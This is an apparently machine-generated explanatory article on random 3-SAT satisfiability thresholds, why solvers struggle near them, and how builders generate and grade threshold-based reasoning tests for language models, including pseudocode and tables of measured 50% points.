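# Testing machine reasoning with constraint problems generated near satisfiability thresholds

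## What is a satisfiability threshold, and why build a reasoning test on it?

A satisfiability threshold is the number of constraints per variable above which large, randomly generated logic problems almost never have solutions. Each problem asks for a setting of true/false variables that meets a list of constraints. Almost every large random problem below the threshold has a solution, and the change is abrupt. For 3-SAT, the standard problem of this type, the threshold is about 4.267 constraints per variable, and conventional solving programs need the most computation close to that ratio. Computer scientists have studied this pattern since the early 1990s. More recently, researchers have used it to write reasoning tests for large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots.

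A reasoning test, or benchmark, is usually a fixed list of questions published with their answers. Language models learn from text collected from the web, so their training data can include the test questions or data that closely resembles them. *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2025) calls this contamination, and it may raise scores. A model can then answer from recall, and we can't tell from the score alone whether it reasoned. Many benchmarks also require knowledge of the world as well as deduction, so a wrong answer may mean only that the model lacked a fact. Hazra and colleagues chose random 3-SAT to avoid both problems.

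### The 3-SAT problem

A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, and each clause is a list of three literals. A literal is a variable or its negation. The task is to make every variable true or false so that every clause has at least one true literal. Here is a formula with four variables and seven clauses, where ¬ stands for "not" and ∨ for "or":

- A ∨ B ∨ C
- A ∨ ¬B ∨ D
- A ∨ ¬C ∨ ¬D
- ¬A ∨ B ∨ D
- ¬A ∨ B ∨ ¬D
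- ¬A ∨ ¬B ∨ C
- ¬A ∨ ¬B ∨ ¬C

Suppose A is true. If B is also true, then ¬A ∨ ¬B ∨ C requires C to be true, while ¬A ∨ ¬B ∨ ¬C requires it to be false. If B is false, then ¬A ∨ B ∨ D requires D to be true, while ¬A ∨ B ∨ ¬D requires it to be false. So A must be false. This satisfies the four clauses that contain ¬A and leaves B ∨ C, ¬B ∨ D and ¬C ∨ ¬D. Setting B to true forces D to be true and C to be false, which gives every clause a true literal.

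An assignment that satisfies a formula is called a witness. Of the 16 possible assignments for this formula, only two are witnesses, the one found above and the one with A, B and D false and C true. Adding the clause A ∨ ¬B ∨ C eliminates the first, and adding A ∨ B ∨ ¬C eliminates the second. The resulting nine-clause formula has no witness, so it is unsatisfiable.

The density α of a formula is the number of clauses m divided by the number of variables n. It is 1.75 for the seven-clause formula and 2.25 for the nine-clause one. To draw a random formula of a given density, a program picks three different variables for each clause and negates each with probability one half.

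In the decision version of the problem, the solver says whether a witness exists, and in the search version it has to produce one. The two are logically close, since a program that always decides correctly can also find a witness. It sets A to true, checks whether the formula is still satisfiable, switches A to false if not, and moves on to B. The versions differ much more as tests, because a bare "yes" may be a guess, whereas a random assignment to 75 variables satisfies 320 random clauses with a probability of about 3 in 10^19. A witness is also quick to check, with one pass through the clauses, but nobody knows a comparably short kind of proof that works for every unsatisfiable formula.

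3-SAT is NP-complete, so a fast method for all 3-SAT formulas would yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Many planning, scheduling and packing problems translate into it. In October 2026 two groups found algorithms that beat the exponential running time most theorists had expected. But Majdoddin (2026) calculates in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* that even an improved version becomes the faster option only at about 2^420 clauses, so practical solving is unchanged.

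### Counting the expected solutions

A short calculation shows why solutions must run out as the density rises. Fix one assignment and draw a random clause. The assignment violates the clause only if all three literals come out false, which happens with probability 1/8. It therefore survives m independent clauses with probability (7/8)^m. There are 2^n assignments, so the expected number of witnesses is

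2^n · (7/8)^m = (2 · (7/8)^α)^n.

This is the case k = 3 of a general formula for clauses of k literals, 2^n(1 − 1/2^k)^m, which Gamarnik (2026) gives in *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas*. The expression inside the outer brackets equals one when α = ln 2 / ln(8/7), or about 5.19. Above that density it is less than one, so the expected number of witnesses shrinks towards zero as n grows. By Markov's inequality, the probability that a formula has at least one witness is at most the expected number of witnesses, so it goes to zero too. The threshold for 3-SAT is therefore at most about 5.19.

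The true threshold is almost a full clause per variable lower, because the average number of witnesses can be large even when most formulas have none. If one formula in a thousand had a million witnesses and the rest had none, the average would be a thousand, but only 0.1% of the formulas would be satisfiable. Random formulas with 100 variables and 427 clauses have about 219,000 witnesses on average, yet a large share of them are unsatisfiable.

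Random 3-SAT behaves somewhat like this because witnesses come in bunches. A formula that has one witness usually has some variables that can change value without violating any clause. If ten variables can do so independently, one witness becomes 1,024. All of them count toward the average, although one is enough to make the formula satisfiable.

Physicists found a way to correct for this. They treated the formula like a disordered magnet and used the cavity method, which calculates how the system responds when one variable is added. This let them estimate how many clusters of witnesses survive as clauses accumulate. For 3-SAT, they estimated that the last clusters disappear at a density of about 4.267.

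### What mathematicians have proved

Chvátal and Reed conjectured in 1992 that a threshold exists and proved it for 2-SAT, the version with two literals per clause, where the threshold is one clause per variable. Friedgut proved in 1999 that for longer clauses too, the probability of satisfiability drops from near one to near zero within a range of densities that narrows as the number of variables, n, grows. He did not show that the location of this range converges as n grows. Ding, Sly and Sun then proved that, for all sufficiently large clause lengths k, the threshold exists and lies where physicists had predicted.

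That left small k open, including the case used in nearly all the tests. Carenini proved in 2026 that the threshold exists for every k from 3 upwards, and OpenAI published another proof shortly afterwards, which its internal AI model had found. The central idea in Gamarnik's exposition of the OpenAI proof also helps explain how a formula becomes unsatisfiable. A variable is frozen if it has the same value in every witness. A new clause can make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable only if every variable in the clause is frozen to the value that makes its literal false. In the seven-clause example only A is frozen, which is why it took two more clauses to make the formula unsatisfiable. If f of the n variables are frozen, the next random clause makes the formula unsatisfiable with probability (f/2n)^3. The proof shows that, averaged over the number of clauses, f is only of the order of the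 cube root of n. The clause count at which satisfiability fails therefore varies little from one random formula to another. Comparing large formulas with pairs of smaller ones then shows that the density at which satisfiability fails converges.

Whether a threshold exists is a separate question from whether it lies at 4.267. The table in *The complexity threshold of random 3-SAT* shows the upper bound falling from 5.191 in 1983, by the counting argument above, to 4.490 in 2009. Vorobyev (2026), in *An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold*, lowered it to within about a thousandth of the physicists' figure. A month later Achlioptas and Vorobyev (2026), in *The random k-SAT threshold is at most the survey propagation prediction*, proved that the 3-SAT threshold is no higher than the value the physicists had predicted, and calculated that this value lies just below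 4.26678429403. No known lower bound comes as close, and the best one Vorobyev lists is 3.52, which other researchers obtained by analysing algorithms that find witnesses. Panchenko (2026), in *The satisfiability threshold for random K-SAT and the zero-temperature Mézard-Parisi formula*, has since expressed the threshold exactly as an optimization formula, but he lists as open whether its value agrees with the physicists' simpler recipe for every k.

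For 3-SAT, it has been proved that a threshold exists and is at most 4.26679 clauses per variable. The evidence that it is no lower comes from the cavity method and numerical experiments. The cavity method has a good record here, since its prediction for large k has been proved. *Fast almost-uniform sampling of random k-SAT solutions* (He, Li and Yang, 2026) gives that proved value as 2^k ln 2 − (1 + ln 2)/2, up to an error that vanishes as k grows. The simple estimate from the expected number of satisfying assignments is too high by only half a clause per variable for large k, compared with 0.92 for 3-SAT. Someone building a test with 75 variables has to measure where satisfiability drops off in any case, because the drop is gradual in small formulas and its midpoint need not be at 4.267.

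### How solvers search

A solver, in what follows, is a conventional program that decides satisfiability. The classic design is a backtracking search called DPLL, after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland. It repeats four steps:

1. Remove every clause that already has a true literal, and strike false literals from the others.
2. If some clause has a single literal left, make that literal true and return to step 1. This is unit propagation.
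3. If some clause has no literals left, the current choices contradict each other. Go back to the most recent free choice and try the other value. If both values have failed, go back one choice further.
4. Otherwise choose an unset variable, give it a value, and return to step 1.

The formula is satisfiable if the search reaches a point where no clauses remain, and unsatisfiable if both values of the first variable fail. On the seven-clause example, DPLL might start by setting A and B to true. Unit propagation then makes C true, which is a contradiction because ¬A ∨ ¬B ∨ ¬C has no literals left. The search switches B to false, propagation makes D true, and ¬A ∨ B ∨ ¬D fails. The search then sets A to false and B to true, and propagation supplies values for C and D that satisfy the formula. The number of contradictions the search meets, two in this case, is called the conflict count and is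 a common measure of how hard a formula is for a solver.

Most modern solvers add conflict-driven clause learning, or CDCL. After each contradiction, the solver identifies which earlier choices caused it and adds a clause that rules out that combination. The first contradiction in the example depends only on A and B both being true, so the solver adds ¬A ∨ ¬B. The second contradiction, combined with this new clause, shows that A can never be true. This saves no work in a formula this small, but in a large one the same bad combination would otherwise recur in thousands of branches. CDCL solvers can also jump back over several choices at once, restart the search while keeping their learned clauses, and favour variables involved in recent contradictions. MiniSat, which Hazra and colleagues used to label their formulas, is a CDCL solver.

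Local search instead starts with a complete assignment, usually a random one, and repairs it. WalkSAT, the best-known method, picks a violated clause and flips one of its three variables, chosen either at random or to break as few other clauses as possible. If the example starts with all four variables true, only ¬A ∨ ¬B ∨ ¬C fails. Flipping A fixes that clause but breaks A ∨ ¬C ∨ ¬D, and flipping C then satisfies every clause. *A New Method for Solving Hard Satisfiability Problems* (Selman, Levesque and Mitchell, 1992) described an earlier relative, GSAT, as a procedure for finding models, "model" being the logician's word for a witness. On an unsatisfiable formula, local search keeps flipping variables until someone stops it, and its failure to find a witness doesn't prove that none exists.

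### Why effort peaks near the threshold

The work a solver does, plotted against density, follows a curve known as easy-hard-easy. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, plotted it for random formulas with 75 variables. At low densities, nearly every formula was satisfiable and MiniSat made few branching decisions. The median number of decisions peaked near a density of 4.26, where the share of satisfiable formulas was falling steeply, and then declined as nearly all formulas became unsatisfiable. Hazra and colleagues found the same peak in MiniSat's running time. They use the term "hard region" for the densities at which both satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas occur.

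On the left side of the curve, formulas have few clauses and many satisfying assignments. Most early choices leave some of them reachable, and the solver stops at the first one it finds. As clause density rises, satisfying assignments become scarce, and more of the early choices are mistakes that the solver has to find and undo.

Above the threshold, there is usually no satisfying assignment to find, so the solver must rule out every branch, and the amount of work depends on how early each branch fails. As a rough illustration, suppose a simple search sets 75 variables in a fixed order and abandons a branch only when some clause has three false literals. After d variables there are 2^d partial assignments, and a clause can eliminate one only if all three of its variables have been set. With 320 clauses, a density of 4.267, the expected number of surviving partial assignments peaks at about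 8 billion, after 49 variables. With 600 clauses, a density of 8, it peaks at about 23 million, after 36 variables, because the extra clauses cut branches off sooner. MiniSat does vastly less work than this on either formula, but it benefits from early contradictions in the same way.

Problems near the threshold therefore combine the difficulties of both sides. They have few or no solutions, and a solver must follow a wrong branch a long way before reaching a contradiction.

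*Where the Really Hard Problems Are* (Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor, 1991) tried to explain why problems such as graph colouring, which are very hard in theory, kept proving easy when people tried random examples. The three researchers ran backtracking searches on random graphs with varying numbers of connections. The searches took far more work at about the connectivity where the probability of a solution fell to near zero, a narrow band that the earlier random examples had mostly missed. On the hard cases, a good colouring algorithm backtracked again and again, sometimes all the way to the beginning. The researchers attributed this to near-solutions, assignments that fail only when they are almost complete and that differ from one another in many places. They found similar peaks for Hamilton circuits (closed tours that visit every node once), the travelling salesman problem and satisfiability,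 and conjectured that every NP-complete problem has such a critical value, with the hard cases around it.

Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor reported in 1991 that 2-SAT has no satisfiability threshold, and saw this as a reason why it is easy. Chvátal and Reed proved the next year that 2-SAT does have a threshold, at one clause per variable. Since 2-SAT is still easy, an abrupt change in satisfiability does not guarantee that problems are hard. Cheeseman and his colleagues were also able to produce hard satisfiability problems only by translating hard graph-colouring problems.

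Mitchell, Selman and Levesque (1992) showed in *Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems* that random formulas, which often look surprisingly easy, are hard when generated from the right distribution with the right parameters. For 3-SAT and a DPLL-style solver, difficulty peaked at about 4.3 clauses per variable. They offered these hard formulas as a benchmark for satisfiability programs, so using the hard region for testing is about as old as its discovery.

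### What attracts test builders

These formulas are useful for testing language models for many of the same reasons they were useful for comparing solvers. The supply of new problems is practically unlimited. With 75 variables there are 540,200 possible clauses, and there are more than 10^1,100 ways to choose 320 of them, so the builder can discard a test after one use and draw another. The builder can also control difficulty by choosing the number of variables and the density. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, held the number of variables at 75 and generated 320 formulas at each of five densities from 3.5 to 5.5. Most reasoning benchmarks offer no such control, and their builders have to estimate difficulty from how people or earlier models performed.

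Grading is exact. A few lines of code can verify a witness, and at these sizes a solver can determine in advance whether one exists, so scoring does not depend on a human marker or a second language model. A formula also contains everything needed to solve it. Hazra and colleagues gave models a second version in ordinary words, in which each clause becomes a diner who likes some dishes and dislikes others. The model has to choose a menu that satisfies every diner, and knowing about food does not help.

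## Are problems near the threshold always hard?

Solvers work hardest on random 3-SAT formulas near the threshold, but this observation about solvers often gets mixed up with two stronger claims.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case. Because 3-SAT is NP-complete, no algorithm can solve every 3-SAT formula in polynomial time (a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the formula's size) unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. The formulas that take a given algorithm too long may be rare and contrived, so a test builder can't infer from NP-completeness alone how hard randomly drawn formulas will be.

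Typical hardness is the claim that, at some density, every algorithm takes a long time on most random formulas. Nobody has proved this for 3-SAT at any density, and a proof that most such formulas need more than polynomial time would show that P and NP differ.

It is much easier to show that problems are hard for a particular algorithm. MiniSat's easy-hard-easy curve is experimental evidence of such hardness, and there are also theorems. DPLL and CDCL solvers draw all their conclusions by resolution, the rule that derives B ∨ C from A ∨ B and ¬A ∨ C. Mathematicians have proved that any solver limited to this rule needs exponential time on almost all large random 3-SAT formulas with a density above 5.6. The formulas on the right-hand side of the curve are therefore easy only compared with those at the peak. Experimenters who ran three complete solvers of different designs also found that the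 density at which running time went from polynomial to exponential depended on the solver.

### Thresholds without hard problems

A program can solve any 2-SAT formula in time proportional to its length, even near the threshold of one clause per variable. The clause A ∨ B means that if A is false then B must be true, and if B is false then A must be true. A formula with n variables and m clauses can therefore be drawn as a network of 2n literals joined by 2m arrows, each arrow standing for one of these implications. The formula is unsatisfiable exactly when, for some variable, the arrows lead from the variable to its negation and back. A standard graph algorithm can find all such loops in a single run.

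The network also explains the threshold. At density α, each literal has α outgoing arrows on average. When α is below one, a chain of implications usually ends after a few steps, while above one it can spread through the whole formula and reach a contradiction.

Random 3-XORSAT looks more like 3-SAT. Each constraint specifies whether an odd or even number of its three variables are true. The threshold is about 0.918 constraints per variable. As in 3-SAT, an estimate based on the expected number of solutions is too high. Each constraint halves that number, so it falls below one only when there are more constraints than variables.

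Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for simultaneous equations, solves these problems in polynomial time. Suppose an odd number of A, B and C are true and an even number of A, B and D are true. Adding the two constraints cancels A and B, so exactly one of C and D is true. Repeating this step leaves a few free variables, which can take any value, and a formula for each of the others.

A backtracking solver does badly here because it does not add constraints together. Sheshadri (2026), in *Contested Cluster Selectors*, ran DPLL on random 3-XORSAT near the threshold and listed the variables it kept setting and unsetting. Of the 81 variables at the top of these lists, only 10 were free. DPLL spent most of its effort guessing values that elimination would have calculated, so the difficulty came from the method. For the same reason, parity constraints rewritten as ordinary clauses can be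 hard for solvers even at low density.

Some formulas far from the threshold are also hard. *A New Class of Hard 3-SAT Instances* (Žnidarič, 2005) generated 3-SAT formulas with exactly one satisfying assignment and as few clauses as possible. These formulas lie below the threshold density, yet both complete solvers and local search took longer on them than on random formulas near the threshold. Random generation will almost never produce such a formula, because nearly all random formulas at these densities have a great many satisfying assignments.

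### How witnesses become hard to reach

Witnesses become harder to reach well before they disappear. At low density, nearly all the witnesses of a random formula form one connected region, which a search can move through by flipping one variable at a time. As more clauses are added, this region breaks up into clusters, a change physicists call clustering. Moving from one cluster to another then requires changing a number of variables proportional to n. Condensation occurs at a higher density, after which a few large clusters hold most of the witnesses.

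A variable can also be frozen within a cluster, meaning that it has the same value in every witness in that cluster, even if it has the opposite value throughout another.

*Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Skenderi, Buffoni and colleagues, 2026) places clustering for 4-SAT at a density of 9.38, condensation at 9.547 and the satisfiability threshold at 9.931. For 3-SAT, clustering and condensation coincide at 3.86, and the solutions split up in a different way that physicists understand less well.

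Mathematicians have confirmed much of this picture for long clauses. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Single-Variable Connectivity in Random k-SAT* that, up to a certain density, a polynomial-time algorithm can join almost any two witnesses by single flips without violating a clause. At slightly higher densities the witnesses lie in widely separated regions, and any path of single flips between two regions passes through an assignment that violates a number of clauses proportional to n. For a range of densities after the regions separate, any variable of a typical witness can still be reversed with a number of flips of order log n. Only beyond that range do most variables freeze, meaning that reversing one requires changing a constant fraction of all the others.

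Once most variables are frozen within their clusters, the right value for one depends on choices made far away in the formula, so any method that sets variables one at a time by looking at nearby clauses can't determine it from those clauses. For a related reason, local search gets stuck at assignments that violate only a few clauses but that no short series of flips can improve.

In Sheshadri's experiments, one formula with 15 variables and 64 clauses had five witnesses, and five of its variables had the same value in all of them. When unit propagation set two of these fixed variables, the value was right 74% and 78% of the time. For two unfixed variables that caused much of the backtracking, the value matched a witness only 54% of the time, little better than chance. We can't conclude much about large formulas from a single one of this size, but it shows how local evidence can mislead a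 solver.

When clauses are long, solutions exist at much higher densities than those at which any known algorithm finds them quickly. The satisfiability threshold is close to 2^k ln 2, while the best search algorithm that He and colleagues describe works up to about 2^k ln k / k, a fraction of the threshold that shrinks towards zero as k grows. Several broad families of algorithms provably fail at or before a constant multiple of 2^k ln k / k. Theorists have conjectured that every polynomial-time algorithm stops working near the clustering density, but this remains open. XORSAT is a reason for caution, since its solutions also form clusters but Gaussian elimination finds them efficiently.

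### Where each search method stops

An algorithmic threshold is the density above which a given search method stops finding solutions to large random formulas, even where solutions exist. Skenderi and colleagues estimated these thresholds with RandCSPBench, a benchmark built to compare conventional methods with graph neural networks. These networks pass messages between the variables and clauses of a formula. They are trained on constraint problems and are not language models.

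The benchmark covers densities from 3 to 5 in steps of 0.1 for 3-SAT, and from 8 to 10 for 4-SAT. The main sets have 16 to 256 variables, with 400 test formulas for each combination of size and density in 3-SAT and 200 in 4-SAT. A further set goes up to 16,384 variables. The benchmark also includes colouring random graphs with three or five colours. The task is always to produce a solution.

To locate a method's threshold, the researchers plotted its success rate against density for several formula sizes. As formulas grow, the curve should approach a sudden step, and the curves for different sizes should cross at the density where that step occurs. When the curves did not cross cleanly, the researchers could only bound the threshold.

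| Method | Type | 3-SAT | 4-SAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focused Metropolis Search | local search | 4.2 | 9.8 |
| Survey propagation with decimation | message passing | 4.2 | 9.7 |
| Simulated annealing | random search with falling noise | 4.1 | 9.5 |
| QuerySAT | graph neural network | 4.1 | 9.1 |
| NeuroSAT | graph neural network | 3.8 | at most about 8.1 |
| Satisfiability threshold | | 4.267 | 9.931 |

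Focused Metropolis Search, the best method overall, is closely related to WalkSAT. It picks a violated clause and one of its variables at random, and flips the variable if this does not increase the number of violated clauses. In 3-SAT, it accepts a flip with probability 0.37 if the flip adds one violated clause, and with probability 0.37², or about 0.14, if it adds two. Survey propagation uses the cavity method to estimate how strongly the clauses push each variable towards a value, then fixes one variable and repeats.

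In 3-SAT, all the methods except NeuroSAT keep working beyond a density of 3.86, where clustering begins. In 4-SAT, Focused Metropolis Search works even beyond the condensation threshold. These changes in the solution space make search harder, but they don't make every method fail.

Skenderi and colleagues conclude that 3-SAT is the easier case near the threshold and that comparing methods on it alone means little. The neural network results support this well. QuerySAT reaches 96% of the satisfiability threshold in 3-SAT and 92% in 4-SAT, and NeuroSAT falls from 89% to at most about 82%. But Focused Metropolis Search reaches 98.4% and 98.7%, which are indistinguishable because the estimates behind them have only two digits.

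The benchmark also reports the share of satisfiable formulas that each method solved, up to 256 variables. Focused Metropolis Search solved 99.98% in 3-SAT and 95.15% in 4-SAT, while QuerySAT solved 92.38% and 66.57%. Part of the drop from 3-SAT to 4-SAT comes from the densities chosen, which start at 70% of the threshold for 3-SAT and 81% for 4-SAT, so the 3-SAT set has more easy formulas. The researchers counted a formula as satisfiable only if at least one of their methods solved it, so these shares may be too high.

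An algorithmic threshold also depends on how long the method is allowed to run. Simulated annealing and Focused Metropolis Search reach higher densities when their running time grows faster than the size of the formula, and NeuroSAT did much better with 2n rounds of message passing than with a fixed 32. Anyone who uses algorithmic thresholds to identify a language model's search method would have to account for running time.

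### How effort grows with size

Small formulas are easy even at the threshold density. A formula with ten variables has only 1,024 possible assignments. At the threshold it has 43 clauses and, on average, about three satisfying assignments. A program that tries every assignment and abandons each one at its first violated clause makes about 8,200 clause checks, since an assignment violates a random clause one time in eight. Backtracking is far more efficient. On random formulas at a density of 4.27, Sheshadri's plain DPLL made 28 recursive calls with 20 variables, 54 with 30, and 533 with 50.

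Mu and Hoos (2015), in *On the Empirical Time Complexity of Random 3-SAT at the Phase Transition*, measured how solving time grew on larger formulas. One complete solver they tested, a refined DPLL program called kcnfs, took a median of 0.04 seconds at 200 variables, 27.6 seconds at 400 and 3,896 seconds at 550 (more than an hour). Every 50 extra variables multiplied the time by about five.

To check that this growth was exponential, they fitted two curves to the results up to 400 variables and tested them on larger formulas. At 550 variables, the exponential curve, proportional to 1.034^n, predicted a time between 2,622 and 4,902 seconds, while the best power law, roughly n^12, predicted at most 1,402 seconds. Extending the exponential curve down to 75 variables, well outside the fitted range, gives about half a millisecond. Even allowing for error in that estimate, a 75-variable formula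 is clearly trivial for a good solver.

How hard it is to find a satisfying assignment at the threshold depends on the solver. On satisfiable formulas, WalkSAT's median time grew roughly as n^3.2, from 0.056 seconds at 600 variables to 0.385 at 1,000. A few runs with up to 5,000 variables were also consistent with polynomial growth. Mu and Hoos fitted kcnfs's times on satisfiable formulas separately, so unsatisfiable ones don't distort the comparison. That curve is also exponential and gives about 14 minutes at 550 variables.

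### What this means for tests that use 3-SAT

Most threshold-based tests of language models use 3-SAT, the case in which simple search methods do best. For satisfiable formulas, the label "hard region" refers to how much work complete solvers must do. A model that finds a satisfying assignment for 75 variables at a density of 4.2 could not have done so by blind guessing, but it could have done so by flipping variables in violated clauses. On unsatisfiable formulas, however, local search does not help, and the complete solvers in practical use take exponential time.

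The clustering of solutions cannot by itself explain why a language model's accuracy falls near 4.267 clauses per variable. Clustering and algorithmic thresholds describe the limit of very large formulas, but tests often use 75 variables or fewer. At those sizes there are simpler explanations, such as the scarcity of satisfying assignments or the growing number of clauses to track.

A builder who wants problems that are hard for more methods could use 4-SAT or five-colouring, as Skenderi and colleagues recommend for neural solvers. But a language model has to read about three times as much for 4-SAT as for 3-SAT. At the threshold, a 4-SAT formula with 75 variables has about 745 clauses and 2,980 literals, compared with 320 clauses and 960 literals for 3-SAT.

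### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Until October 2026, theorists' standard assumption about how hard 3-SAT is in the worst case was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed in 1999. It held that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on some formulas with n variables. NP-completeness gives a much weaker guarantee, since even if P and NP differ, an algorithm could take more than polynomial time and still be far faster than 2^(cn).

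The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is false. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on October 16 without human input, and the result has a machine-checked proof in Lean. OpenAI independently published a refutation, also with a Lean proof. Simpler proofs followed, and Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reports an elementary 18-page one by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass.

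*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one of OpenAI's algorithms with a small example. The clauses A ∨ B and B ∨ C have five witnesses. With true written as 1 and false as 0, the B in the second clause is replaced by the mixture (1 − T)·B + T·C, where T is a number that the algorithm can vary. The count of witnesses is then 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the second clause contains only C, so the formula splits into two separate parts with three witnesses and one witness, and the count is 3 × 1 = 3. From this count and the slope at T = 1, which is −2, the algorithm can follow the line back to T = 0 and recover the original count of five.

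In a large formula, the algorithm chooses values of T at which the formula almost splits into small groups of variables. It counts each group separately and reconstructs a polynomial from its values and rates of change. Calculating the rates of change takes the most computation.

The new bound on the running time is 2 raised to a constant times n·log log n/√(log n). The saving grows very slowly with n. If the constant were one and the logarithms natural, the exponent would be about 0.70n at 75 variables, 0.71n at a million and 0.36n at 10^100. For formulas of limited density, OpenAI's proof gives a slightly better bound, without the factor log log n. Dias and Lima calculated that the constant in this second bound is about 600,000 for random 3-SAT at the threshold. With that constant, the guaranteed time is worse than trying all 2^n assignments unless n has more than 500 billion binary digits.

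The refutation does change what theorists can claim about very large problems. Many proofs that other problems need a certain amount of time assumed the hypothesis, so they no longer establish their conclusions. Lance Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that those conclusions may still be true. He also notes that the algorithm gives nothing new for some other NP problems, such as the travelling salesman problem, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

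A weaker hypothesis from 1990 may replace the old assumption. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) argue for it in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* and prove it equivalent to the statement that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^(1−ε)) for any constant ε > 0. The new algorithms are far slower than that. They are also far slower than polynomial time, so P versus NP remains open.

The algorithms apply to every 3-SAT formula, including random ones at the threshold. So although resolution-based solvers provably need exponential time on large random formulas of high density, the best possible algorithm does not. As with XORSAT, the proof of hardness applied to one way of reasoning, and a different way avoids it. Unlike Gaussian elimination, though, the new algorithms are not useful in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's faster algorithm tries every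 assignment on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. Majdoddin derived a limit for the kind of recursion that Anthropic's algorithm uses: even with better constants, it cannot beat the best earlier algorithms on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables.

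## How is a test set generated near the threshold?

A short program can generate the whole test. The builder chooses a number of variables and a density. The program then draws random formulas, labels each with a solver, counts the witnesses, words the problem and grades the reply:

```
generate(n, density):
    m = round(density * n)
    F = empty list
    repeat m times:
        pick 3 different variables from 1..n at random
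        negate each with probability 1/2
        add the clause to F
    label = solver(F)          # satisfiable or unsatisfiable
    count = number of witnesses of F
    return F, label, count, wording(F)

grade(F, label, reply):
    if reply is an assignment:
        correct if every clause of F has a true literal
    else if reply is "no solution":
        correct if label is unsatisfiable
    else:
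        record as no answer
```

### A test with 20 variables

A formula with 20 variables has 1,048,576 possible assignments. A computer can try them all, so the builder can check every label and every count without relying on a solver. Such formulas are also easy for solvers. In *Experimental results on the crossover point in random 3-SAT*, Crawford and Auton (1996) ran a DPLL program that needed one or two branching decisions and about a hundredth of a second on formulas of this size.

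The next choice is the density. With 20 variables, each extra clause raises it by 0.05, so finer steps are impossible. Hazra and colleagues used formulas with 3 to 10 variables. For several of these sizes, they used the smallest step that gave a whole number of clauses, such as 0.25 for four variables and 0.1 for ten. They generated 300 formulas at each step between densities of 1 and 11, then drew a pool of about 5,000 for their experiments. The example uses 92 clauses, which gives a density of 4.6 rather than 4.267, for a reason explained below.

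Whoever generates the formulas must decide whether to allow repeated clauses. There are 9,120 different clauses on 20 variables, and more than a third of random 92-clause formulas contain at least one of them twice. Crawford and Auton allowed repeats, and found that excluding them slightly lowered the share of satisfiable formulas at 20 and 40 variables. Repeats matter much more in very small formulas. Only eight different clauses exist on three variables. At density 11, the highest that Hazra and colleagues used, a three-variable formula has 33 clauses, so at least 25 of them are repeats that add no constraint.

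The solver then labels the formula as satisfiable or unsatisfiable. Some builders also pair each satisfiable formula with an almost identical unsatisfiable one, or keep only formulas that some model gets wrong.

Counting witnesses is optional but useful, because two satisfiable formulas of the same size and density can have very different numbers of witnesses. Hazra and colleagues counted them with a program called D4 and divided the count by 2^n to get what they call the satisfiability ratio, the probability that a random assignment is a witness. With 20 variables and 92 clauses, the expected number of witnesses is 2^20 · (7/8)^92, or about 4.8. Roughly half the formulas have none, so the satisfiable ones have about ten each on average, and a random guess finds one about once in 110,000 tries.

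### Why 4.267 is too low for small formulas

In small formulas, the density at which half are satisfiable (the 50% point) is higher than 4.267. In the extreme case of three variables, there are eight possible clauses and each rules out exactly one of the eight assignments, so a formula is unsatisfiable only if it contains all eight clauses. If clauses are drawn at random, it takes between 19 and 20 to have an even chance of including all eight, which is a density of about 6.4.

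To find out how quickly this effect fades, Crawford and Auton generated formulas with 20 to 300 variables, mostly 10,000 at each combination of size and clause count. They estimated the number of clauses at the 50% point for every size and fitted a curve:

m ≈ 4.258n + 58.26n^(−2/3)

For 20 variables the formula gives 93 clauses, a density of 4.65. The 50% point in the raw data is slightly lower, with 50.4% of formulas satisfiable at 92 clauses and 46.9% at 93. For 10 variables the formula gives 55 clauses, a density of 5.5, but 10 variables is outside the fitted range, and Crawford and Auton noted that small formulas need a further correction. A later fit by Mu and Hoos gives 92.5 clauses for 20 variables and 52 for 10, or a density of 5.2. A builder working with 10 variables should measure the 50% point directly rather than rely on either fit. This requires labelling a few thousand formulas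 at each clause count, which takes very little time.

The fits are also unreliable for very large formulas. Mu and Hoos found that Crawford and Auton's curve gives too few clauses there, since it levels off at 4.258. *Revisiting the cavity-method threshold for random 3-SAT* (2017) points out that mathematicians later ruled out many of the scaling rules behind such fits. Its simulations, with millions of formulas for most sizes, put the threshold at no more than 4.262 under a mild assumption, which conflicts with the physicists' 4.267. The dispute hardly matters for test builders, since the gap is only a tenth of a clause at 20 variables.

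Using 4.267 at every size matters more. Crawford and Auton's data show the effect:

| Variables | Clauses at density 4.267 | Share satisfiable | Clauses at the 50% point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 85 | about two thirds (extrapolated) | 92 |
| 40 | 171 | 61% | 176 |
| 60 | 256 | 59% | 260 |
| 100 | 427 | 54% | 429 |
| 200 | 853 | 50% | 853 |

A model that always answers "satisfiable" would score about 67% on the smallest formulas in this table and 50% on the largest. Someone who plotted its accuracy against size would see a decline and might attribute it to longer problems, even though the model's answer doesn't depend on the formula. Choosing the clause count separately for each size would fix this, as would reporting accuracy on satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas separately.

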